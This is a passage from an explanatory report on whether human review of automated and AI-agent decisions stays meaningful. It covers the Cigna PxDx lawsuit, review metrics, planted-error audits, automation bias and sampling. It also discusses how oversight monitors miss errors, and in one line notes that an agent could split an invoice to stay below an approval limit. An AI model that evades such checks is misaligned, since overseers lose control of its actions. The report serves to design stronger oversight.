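Cigna described the review in more detail in a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). The company said medical directors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information, and could approve the denial if they agreed that the service was unnecessary. Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not provide another. The table compares this evidence with the five conditions.

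| Condition | Evidence | Was it met? |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Cigna says directors approved a denial only if they agreed with it | Probably |
| Relevant facts | Cigna says directors saw the codes, policy and basic claim details; former employees say they saw no patient records | Enough to check a code, too little to judge a patient's needs |
| Competence | The reviewers were doctors | Probably, for common tests |
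| Time | An average of 1.2 seconds in internal documents, which Cigna disputes | No, unless the records are badly wrong |
| Freedom from pressure | Directors received monthly scorecards of the cases they had cleared; Cigna says they had no incentive to deny claims | Doubtful |

Cigna's doctors were probably under more pressure to work quickly than to reach a particular decision. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, which a nurse screens and a medical director reviews, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the PxDx list would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Ordinary reviews would have cost more than the denials saved, so the plan made financial sense only if doctors spent very little time on each claim, regardless of what anyone told them about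 approving or denying it.

Cigna's better argument is that the coverage policy had already settled the question. Under the policy, more than 200 diagnosis codes justify a vitamin D test, and if a claim has none of them, a doctor may reach the same answer after a glance as after ten minutes. Medical judgement would then matter most when Cigna wrote the list. This is a reasonable way to handle simple claims, but it is an argument for dropping the signature and telling customers that software applies the policy, not for treating the signature as meaningful.

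The policy did not settle every case, either. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that found a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna denied the claim. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. About seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid. But Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 285,000 of 300,000 denials would stand without further review.

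Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The main ruling so far is *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California. Cigna argued that it had kept its promise that a medical director would decide medical necessity, because its doctors used the system. The judge rejected this argument, holding that the plan's wording could not mean that an algorithm decides "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also found that the patients had adequately alleged a breach of a California law under which only a competent, licensed health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. He wrote that, at 1.2 seconds a request, the doctors allegedly could not even provide oversight.

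At that stage a court generally has to treat the patients' factual claims as true, so the ruling did not establish that they were. The judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits, and he limited three of the six patients to that claim because Cigna's evidence showed that PxDx had not handled their cases. Claims for unfair competition and for breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in plan members' interests, went ahead for some of the others.

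Cigna has denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", both in a press release (Cigna, 2023) and in its formal answer (Cigna, 2025). The distinction could matter under a law that covers only AI, but it matters much less under the California law, where the issue is whether a qualified professional made the decision.

No court has yet ruled on how the doctors reviewed the claims. By August 2026, two named patients remained in the case and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed using October 2026 to March 2027 to argue over whether the case can proceed as a class action. The court had earlier set a trial for November 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

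### The moral crumple zone

The patients sued the company, not the doctors who signed the denials. In other cases, the person closest to the system gets the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person takes the blame for the failure of a system she had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

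One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which the operators received much of the blame. When an indicator light went out, they thought a valve had closed. But the light going out meant only that the control system had sent a signal to close the valve, which was stuck open. The operators did make mistakes, but a light that showed the valve's actual position might have prevented some of them.

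The clerk who approves an agent's payments could easily end up in the same position. Suppose the agent sends her 300 payments a day and her manager allows an hour for them, or 12 seconds each. After the firm loses $18,400 to the fake supplier, an investigator finds her name beside the payment in the log. The log doesn't record that her screen left out the change of bank details, or that her manager set the time limit. It is true that the clerk approved a fraudulent payment, and everyone else may accept that as a full explanation.

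Blaming her also makes another loss more likely. If the firm concludes she was careless, it will retrain or replace her, and she or her successor will see the same screen for the same 12 seconds. The agent will look more reliable than it is, because the firm has recorded its failure as a human error.

The five conditions help a firm tell a careless clerk from a badly designed job. If the screen showed the change of bank details prominently, and the clerk had been trained to ring the supplier and had time to do so, the firm can fairly hold her responsible for not ringing. If a careful colleague in the same position would also have missed the fraud, whoever designed the job is mainly responsible. The firm could check this by giving several experienced clerks the same payment, on the same screen and with the same time limit.

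A firm can also log what the reviewer saw, how many cases she had that day and whether she could stop the payment, so that an investigator can judge her fairly. Training staff to challenge the agents' recommendations, as the Australian insurer does, helps too, provided that managers accept the resulting delays.

### Testing whether review works

The easiest measure to collect is the override rate, the share of the software's decisions that reviewers change. It has the same weakness as the exception rate, because a low figure can mean either that the software is accurate or that reviewers are not paying attention.

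| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments the agent proposes | 20 | 180 |
| Wrong payments the reviewers stop | 18 | 18 |
| Override rate | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Wrong payments that go out | 2 | 162 |

A high override rate is also ambiguous, because reviewers may be changing correct decisions. Comparing reviewers with each other is more informative. If a firm assigns cases at random and one reviewer overrides far fewer decisions than the others, the firm should find out why, although she may be the only one judging them correctly. Setting a target for overrides would make the rate useless as a measure, because reviewers could meet the target by rejecting payments at random.

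Time per case can show that a proper review was impossible, but not that one took place. A firm can time a few experienced clerks doing the whole check and treat much faster reviews as suspect. Cigna's 1.2 seconds per case would be too short for any check that includes reading the claim. But a clerk may leave a payment open for five minutes without reviewing it.

Averages can also mislead. A clerk who spends five seconds on each of 95 payments and eight minutes on each of the other five averages about 29 seconds per payment. Whether she used her time well depends on whether she chose the right five for the longer review.

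Planting errors gives a more direct answer. The firm adds payments it knows to be wrong to the reviewers' queue, counts how many they stop, and has the software block the rest before any money leaves. If each of the two firms in the table planted 50, reviewers at Firm A would stop about 45 and those at Firm B about five. Firm B could then estimate how many real errors the agent made: if its reviewers stop 10% of wrong payments and they stopped 18 real ones, the agent probably proposed about 180.

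The estimate is rough. With five of 50 planted errors caught, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 4% and 21%, which would mean between about 85 and 415 real errors. The estimate also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. A firm will tend to plant errors it has already thought of, such as a doubled amount, and its reviewers may be much worse at noticing a plausible email from a fraudster. Reviewers who know about the test may also become more careful for a while, or learn to recognise the fakes.

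The best evidence comes from comparing outcomes with and without review. A firm could send a random half of its cases through without review and then audit both halves. This measures what review adds, but it requires a lot of work when errors are rare. To have a good chance of detecting a cut in the error rate from 1% to 0.5%, the firm would have to audit about 4,700 cases in each half. At 20 minutes each, the audits would take over 3,100 hours. Skipping review may also be illegal for decisions about people, and it would be reckless for large payments.

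A cheaper method leaves the review in place. The firm saves the agent's original decisions, and an auditor later decides a random sample of the same cases without seeing the agent's or the reviewer's decision. The firm can then count how often the reviewer corrected the agent and how often she changed a correct decision to a wrong one. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time, a sample of 1,000 cases will contain only about ten of its errors. That is enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches nearly all of them from one who catches almost none, but too few to distinguish one who catches 60% from one who catches 80%. The auditor also needs more information than the reviewer had, or he will probably miss the same errors.

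An insurer could use this method on denials by having doctors read the full patient files for a random sample. Neither ProPublica's article nor Cigna's public reply contains such a comparison. Reading 500 files for ten minutes each would take 83 hours, less than the 100 hours that Cigna's doctors apparently spent on all 300,000 denials.

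## Whether review stays meaningful as volume grows

Auditing 500 denials takes 83 hours whether an insurer has denied 300,000 claims or three million. Reviewing every denial takes ten times as long at the larger volume, and this is where a pessimistic argument about AI agents begins. The argument has four premises:

1. Agents' output grows faster than the hours people have to review it.
2. People detect fewer errors when errors are rare and the software is usually right.
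3. Reviewers lose the skill to judge work they no longer do.
4. No other check fills the gap.

If all four premises are true, review will become nominal as volume grows, even at a firm that gave its reviewers authority, information and time at first. Much depends on the last premise, because a firm with too many cases and inattentive reviewers could still be safe if it had another way to catch errors.

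### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, an expert on algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, makes the strongest policy argument of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, people cannot do the oversight that the policies expect. Second, the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can point to the official who makes the final decision. The agency and its software supplier can then avoid blame for the harm. A weak oversight rule may therefore be worse than none, since without it the agency would have to defend the algorithm itself.

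Volume is part of the problem. Hindi (2025) quotes a source in *Green*, a university news item, as saying that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all, and give evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. It could adopt the algorithm only after this justification passed public review. Robodebt would have struggled to pass, because the department would have needed evidence that people on benefits could correct wrong debts.

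A private firm can automate its invoices without public approval, but it can still accept the same burden of proof. If it tells its auditors that a person reviews every payment, it should know what share of wrong payments that person stops.

However, the claim that people cannot do the job is easy to overstate. A reviewer who stops a third of wrong decisions provides less protection than promised in a policy, but may still be worth the cost.

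### Output and reviewers' hours

At the software company that doubled its output, the number of proposed changes grew twice as fast as the number of reviewers. Other firms could face the same problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 74% of 86 deployed agent systems relied primarily on human evaluation. If people review a fixed share of an agent's cases, ten times the output requires ten times the review. A firm could hire enough reviewers, but their wages would use up much of the saving from automation.

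Correcting errors also takes more time as volume grows. In PYMNTS's *Billtrust CTO Says a 1% AI Error Rate Can Create 100 Problems* (2026), the technology chief of Billtrust, a payments software company, warns that a 1% error rate can create 100 problems a day. This is a vendor's illustration and implies 10,000 transactions a day. If each problem took 20 minutes to correct, the corrections would take 33 hours a day, or the work of about four people.

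The share of cases that need review can differ between systems, though. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. At two minutes per case, the difference is 3,200 hours of review over a million cases. The second system was presumably better at flagging its doubtful answers.

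Output can grow faster than reviewers' hours without making each review more superficial, provided that the firm gets better at choosing which cases to review. But a firm that reviews 30% of its output would have to cut that share to 3% to absorb a tenfold increase with the same staff. If a firm insists on reviewing everything, each review does become more superficial as output outgrows reviewers' hours.

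### One error in a thousand

Suppose one department handles 100,000 cases a month with an error rate of 1%, and another handles 1,000,000 with an error rate of 0.1%. Each has 1,000 errors a month to find.

| | 100,000 cases, 1% wrong | 1,000,000 cases, 0.1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hours to review every case for two minutes | 3,333 | 33,333 |
| Full-time reviewers needed | 21 | 208 |
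| Hours of review per error, if reviewers catch them all | 3.3 | 33 |
| Time per case with 21 reviewers | 2 minutes | 12 seconds |

The second department's software is ten times more accurate, but its reviewers have a harder job. Each has to look at about 1,000 cases, or 33 hours of work, to find one error.

Reviewing everything may also cost more than it saves. If an uncaught error costs $500, reviewers catch half the errors, and an hour of their time costs $40, then the first department spends $133,000 to prevent $250,000 of losses, while the second spends $1.33 million to prevent the same amount.

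*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates how long a person should spend checking an AI draft. In one example, an error that is present takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if it gets through. The worker should stop when another minute of checking is expected to save less than a minute of later work, which happens when the remaining chance of an error falls below 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

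Under this rule, a worker should spend about 12 minutes checking a draft with a 10% chance of error and about 50 seconds checking one with a 1% chance. Both then go out with a 0.85% chance of error. Better AI makes the work faster but not more accurate until the error rate of its drafts falls below 0.85%, when the worker should stop checking. The calculation depends on knowing the error rate and on all errors costing the same, and neither is likely in an accounts department.

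Trusting the AI too much wastes time. In the same example, if more than 8.5% of drafts contain an error and the worker thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are, she saves about 12 minutes a task. But the extra errors later lead to an overall loss of 33.5 minutes.

### Experiments on rare targets

People are also worse at finding things when those things are rare. Most of the evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a weapon in a bag, a tumour in a scan or one letter among others. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of targets people miss can rise from 10% to between 30% and 40% just because targets become less common.

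A meta-analysis combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which about half the images contained a target with searches in which far fewer did, usually 2% to 5%. When targets were rare, people could tell them from the background just as well, but they needed more evidence before reporting one. The researchers found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners.

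Telling people after each image whether they were right made the effect larger, probably because they kept hearing that they had correctly found nothing. A firm that immediately confirms each correct approval might make its clerks less alert in the same way.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The smaller studies found the largest effects, which can mean that studies with weak results went unpublished. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include. Few studies tested targets rarer than 1%. In one experiment with simulated baggage, described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people's miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. One in a thousand is rarer still, although some people search for things nearly that rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers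 for every 1,000 women screened in North America.

Researchers also disagree about why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* and blamed drifting attention. This fits Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay on people who supervise automated plants, which cites experiments from 1950 and says that even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive to a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Shorter sessions should help if attention is the main problem, but if people demand too much evidence, a firm would have to change what they expect to find.

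Unlike someone searching an image, a clerk checking an invoice can compare the billed price with the order price and know when she has finished. But software can make that comparison too, so she is more likely to be left with errors that look right, such as a charge to order 4471 instead of 4417.

### When the software is usually right

Seeing an agent's proposed answer can make a reviewer's own judgement worse. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images by their mix of dark and light cells. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on images that were 60% dark. People working without the AI got 4% of those images wrong, while people who saw its advice got 35% wrong. Warning participants that the AI could make mistakes reduced the error rate only to 32%.

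Expertise doesn't seem to be enough to keep reviewers from accepting an AI's mistakes. *AISIM* tested an AI diagnostic tool on general practitioners and radiologists. When all three of the tool's top suggestions were wrong, doctors who saw them had about 3.8 times the odds (plausible range 1.6 to 8.8) of giving a diagnosis that matched one of them, compared with doctors working without the tool.

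Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer may help keep review meaningful. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* recommends testing this further, after people comparing faces did much worse when the AI was wrong. In a back office, however, a clerk who decides first has to do the whole job herself, so a firm could do this only for a sample of cases.

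Checking written work is closer to what clerks do. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people oversee a coding agent. Participants readily noticed when the agent's code failed a visible test, but when code passed the tests and still contained a defect, they often missed it while feeling highly confident. Some made only general checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

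A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They resolved a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a failure, but in only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. These samples are small, but the results fit what people said in earlier interviews. One said he had become more careful after an AI cited a nonexistent article, while another stopped checking once the system seemed to be doing a good job. Several deliberately checked less when little was at stake, which is sensible if they judge the stakes correctly.

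There is strong evidence that people overlook rare errors and plausible wrong answers, although the size of the effect in office work is unknown. In most of these experiments people still caught some of the errors, often more than half, so review of a reliable agent is likely to weaken before it becomes useless.

### Losing the skill to judge

Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the practice people need to step in when it fails. An operator who only monitors a plant gradually loses the skill of controlling it. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by working on it and seeing the results. Yet people usually have to take over from an automatic system because something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than normal.

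The first people to monitor a system may do it well because they used to do the work by hand. Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have those skills. An accounts clerk who matched invoices for ten years may know that a particular supplier would never change its bank details by email, but a successor who has only ever approved an agent's payments may not.

Frequent exceptions slow this loss. Bainbridge pointed out that operators who handle alarms throughout the day get plenty of practice, so the most reliable systems may require the most training. In the earlier invoice example, replacing the bot with an agent cut the exception rate from 15% to 3%, so the clerks would have one fifth as many difficult invoices to learn from.

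Recent evidence on skill loss is thinner than the evidence on missed errors. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI, but this is only one person's impression. In the second phase of the cell experiment, participants who had worked with the faulty AI without a warning got 24% of the images that were 60% dark wrong. The error rate was 15% for those who had received a warning and 6% for those who had never had the AI's help. The participants seem to have adopted the AI's mistake. Because this happened within one experiment, it shows how people can learn a bad habit but doesn't show how they lose skills over several years.

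A clerk is unlikely to forget how to compare two prices, but she may lose her sense of which requests are odd. A firm can prevent this fairly cheaply by paying for practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. Similarly, an accounts department could give each clerk some invoices to process from scratch, without showing her what the agent did.

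### What a sample can show

Those practice invoices could also serve as an audit. If a firm chooses finished cases at random and has someone decide them again, it can estimate how often the agent is wrong. When the true error rate is *q*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases contain no errors is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 0.5%, the chance that 598 cases are all correct is just under 5%. A firm that audits 598 cases and finds no errors can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%. Lijo gives the general formula:

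*n* = ln 20 / −ln(1 − *q*) ≈ 3/*q*

| To show that the error rate is below | Clean cases needed | Hours at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 199 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 998 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 9,985 |

The total number of cases doesn't appear in the formula. A department with a million cases needs to audit 598, and one with 10,000 needs about 580, because an estimate is slightly more precise when the sample is a noticeable share of the total. For the larger department, 199 hours of careful auditing replaces 33,333 hours of two-minute reviews, and each sampled case gets ten times as much attention. This is a strong reply to the pessimistic argument, because the auditors' hours don't have to grow with the agents' output.

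If the auditors find one error, the firm needs a sample of about 950 cases to reach the same conclusion, and if they find two, it needs about 1,260. Even if the true error rate is only 0.1%, there is a 45% chance that a sample of 598 cases will include at least one error.

Auditors can miss errors, too. If they notice only a third of them, as some of the physicians did, finding no errors in 598 cases shows only that the true error rate is below 1.5%. Auditors should therefore decide each case without seeing the agent's answer.

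A low average error rate can also hide large losses. Suppose a million payments include 1,000 errors that cost $50 each and ten frauds that cost $500,000 each. The error rate is about 0.1%, but the frauds account for $5 million of the $5.05 million in losses. A random sample of 598 payments has only a 0.6% chance of including any of the frauds.

Sampling can also miss a mistake that an AI agent repeats in every similar case, whereas different clerks are more likely to make different mistakes. If an agent misreads one supplier's new invoice format, it may get all 400 of that supplier's invoices wrong. A random sample of 598 from a million cases would have a 79% chance of including none of them. Last month's sample may also not reflect this month's error rate if the firm has since changed the model or given the agent a new type of case. Even an accurate sample only estimates how many errors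 lie outside it and leaves them uncorrected.

### Limits, delays and separate duties

Spending limits help with the losses that random samples miss. If the software requires a person's approval for payments over $50,000, all ten frauds in the example go to a reviewer. If 2,000 payments exceed the limit, reviewing each for ten minutes would take 333 hours, and one in 200 would be fraudulent, instead of one in 100,000. A limit on the agent's total payments per day also caps the damage from a shared failure. Neither limit stops small errors, and an agent could stay below the approval limit by splitting an invoice in two.

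A delay gives people time to discover a mistake while they can still reverse it. For example, a firm could hold any payment to a new bank account for three days. But somebody has to call the supplier during that time, or a fraudster will still get the money, just later. Assigning invoices to departments needs no such delay, because the firm can correct its own books at any time.

Separation of duties is an old accounting rule under which the person who changes a supplier's bank details cannot also release a payment. A firm can apply it to AI agents by giving them different permissions, but two agents may still rely on the same false information. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem in engineering, where two agents' reports may agree only because both used the same faulty model of a part.

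In an accounts department, one agent might enter new bank details from a forged email, and a second might approve the payment because they match the supplier's record. The second check is useful only if it uses another source, such as a call to the phone number on the original contract.

Wang and colleagues also warn against relying too much on a short run of successful tests. Their system made no hazardous changes in 29 test cases, but they say this result does not estimate how safe the system is. Even if the 29 cases had been a random sample, the true error rate could still have been almost 10%.

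### Choosing cases by risk

A firm can review the cases that seem most likely to be wrong instead of choosing cases at random. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the American food-aid programme, which aims to keep payment errors below a target. When AI flagged 60% of the errors it was capable of detecting, 17 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing only the flagged cases, and 25 reached it by adding ordinary review. When it flagged all of them, the numbers were 21 and 27. Ordinary review helped because it could find errors in cases the AI had not flagged, including types of error the AI could not detect. These results come from assumed detection rates, not a trial, but they are a good reason to keep some random checks alongside any system of flags.

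A second AI model can also choose cases for review. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst 30, but together they found 93. Using several models helps because each misses different errors. In an earlier test, *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker caught 60% of 90 planted mistakes. People also examined 316 problems it had flagged in published AI papers and confirmed 83% of them.

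That 83% would not apply to an accounts department where errors are rare. Suppose a second model catches 60% of the 1,000 errors in a million cases and wrongly flags 1% of the correct ones. It will flag 600 real errors and 9,990 correct cases, so only about one flag in 18 will be right, and the other 400 errors would go through. The flags are still useful because reviewing only those cases, for ten minutes each, would take 1,765 hours instead of 33,333. Reviewers who find an error in every 18 cases are also probably more alert than those who find one in every 1,000.

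AI reviewers seem particularly bad at noticing what is missing. The seven errors that no system found in Litvak's test were all omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports the same weakness in AI checks of clinical notes, and five kinds of remedy failed to make detection good enough to use. Physicians in Biro and colleagues' study also missed many omissions, but no more often than they missed other errors. When a firm knows what should be there, such as an order number or a manager's approval, a fixed rule can check for it.

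An AI reviewer may also check less if its prompt says errors are rare. Lijo had one model check the figures in briefs that another model had drafted. When the prompt gave the true error rate, no wrong figures got through. When the prompt understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs. A firm can avoid this by instructing the model to check every figure.

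Companies already use AI in place of some human approvals. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, uses a model to review its agent's actions when fixed rules don't cover them. The model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and users face an interruption in only about 7% of chats. The system saves people from many requests, but these figures don't measure how many harmful actions it lets through.

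### Keeping reviewers alert with planted errors

Planting known errors lets a firm measure its reviewers, and it may also make them better at finding real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T among Ls when only 10% of the screens contained a T. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers added either 50 screens with a known target to the 250 ordinary ones or a short block of 50 screens, half of which had a target. Airports do something similar by adding images of weapons to the scans of passengers' bags.

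The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When people were looking for two letters, they improved mainly on the one they saw more often in the extra screens. An accounts department that plants doubled amounts may therefore get better at finding those but not at finding forged bank details.

Planting about nine wrong cases for every 1,000 real ones would raise the apparent error rate from 0.1% to 1% and add less than 1% to the reviewers' work. But planting errors doesn't solve the problem of reviewing a million cases, so it makes more sense when a firm reviews a smaller number selected by risk.

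Planted errors also do not always work better than other methods. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they improved detection no more than having two people check each scan, although the second person doubles the work. Appeals to reviewers' sense of duty are unreliable. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) found that signing a pledge helped people search for letters but not for cancers. Falsely telling people that they had missed cancers made them miss fewer but also caused more false alarms.

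Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep people attentive, because they would stop trusting it. A firm can reduce this risk by telling staff that some of the errors are tests and revealing each test after they have made their decision.

### How experienced users supervise agents

People who frequently use agents tend to stop approving every action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its AI models, including sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

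Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent, from approving each step to watching what it does and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but the data don't show how many errors supervisors missed. Only 32% of interruptions were to correct the agent or provide missing technical information. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The people who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the agent enough to keep using it, and they may give it harder tasks.

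In other companies' software that used Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of the simplest actions but only 67% of the most complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because some actions were classified as having human involvement when they had none. A quick look is also least likely to reveal a mistake in complex work. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible, but the share would probably be higher in an accounts department that lets agents send payments.

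Most of this evidence concerns programming. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agents' actions in the wider sample, while finance and other office fields each made up no more than a few per cent. Anthropic notes that people can test code before releasing it, whereas checking work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. The data are also from late 2025 and early 2026, so they cover older models.

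Anthropic argues against laws requiring people to approve every action, saying such rules would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. The company sells agents and would benefit from fewer restrictions, but the experiments on rare errors support its point. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93% of agents' permission requests. As with a low override rate, this could mean the requests are reasonable or that nobody reads them.

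Green and Anthropic both doubt that having a person approve each decision gives much protection. Green wants an agency to justify an algorithm before adopting it, while Anthropic emphasises monitoring agents after release. A firm can do both by testing an agent on old cases before it goes live and auditing samples of its work afterwards.

### When supervising the process is enough

Supervising a process means watching its overall results and stopping it when they look wrong. If an agent usually changes the bank details of 12 suppliers a week and changes 60 in one morning, a manager can halt it without reading an invoice. She can also set spending limits, request audit samples and decide which cases need a person.

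For invoices, reconciliations and meter readings, a combination of other checks can replace most case-by-case review. An auditor can usually establish the right answer, most mistakes are small, and the firm can correct many of them later. People still need to approve the few payments that could cause a serious loss, and the firm has to accept some small errors. Oversight of this kind of work can stay meaningful as volume grows, because the combined checks can be more effective than hurried approval of every case.

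The argument against relying on audit samples is much stronger for decisions about people. If an audit shows that fewer than 0.5% of a million benefit decisions are wrong, almost 5,000 could still be wrong, and the audit does nothing for someone outside the sample who has lost her income. The law may also give her the right to human intervention. Auditors may also disagree about the correct decision, especially if it depends on how ill someone is or whether she had a good reason for missing an appointment.

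One solution is to let the software approve claims but have people decide every proposed refusal, with enough time to look at the facts. An insurer would then have to limit the number of refusals to what its reviewers can handle, or hire more reviewers. If its software proposes 150,000 refusals a month, spending ten minutes on each would take 25,000 hours, or about 156 full-time reviewers. If that is too expensive, the insurer could pay the smaller claims without review.

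Supervising a process can also become a formality. Suppose a monthly audit of 598 cases finds three errors. The best estimate of the error rate is 0.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.3%. Someone needs the authority to stop the agent, find out whether the three errors have a common cause and search for similar cases. The firm also needs enough people who can still do the work by hand while the agent is off.
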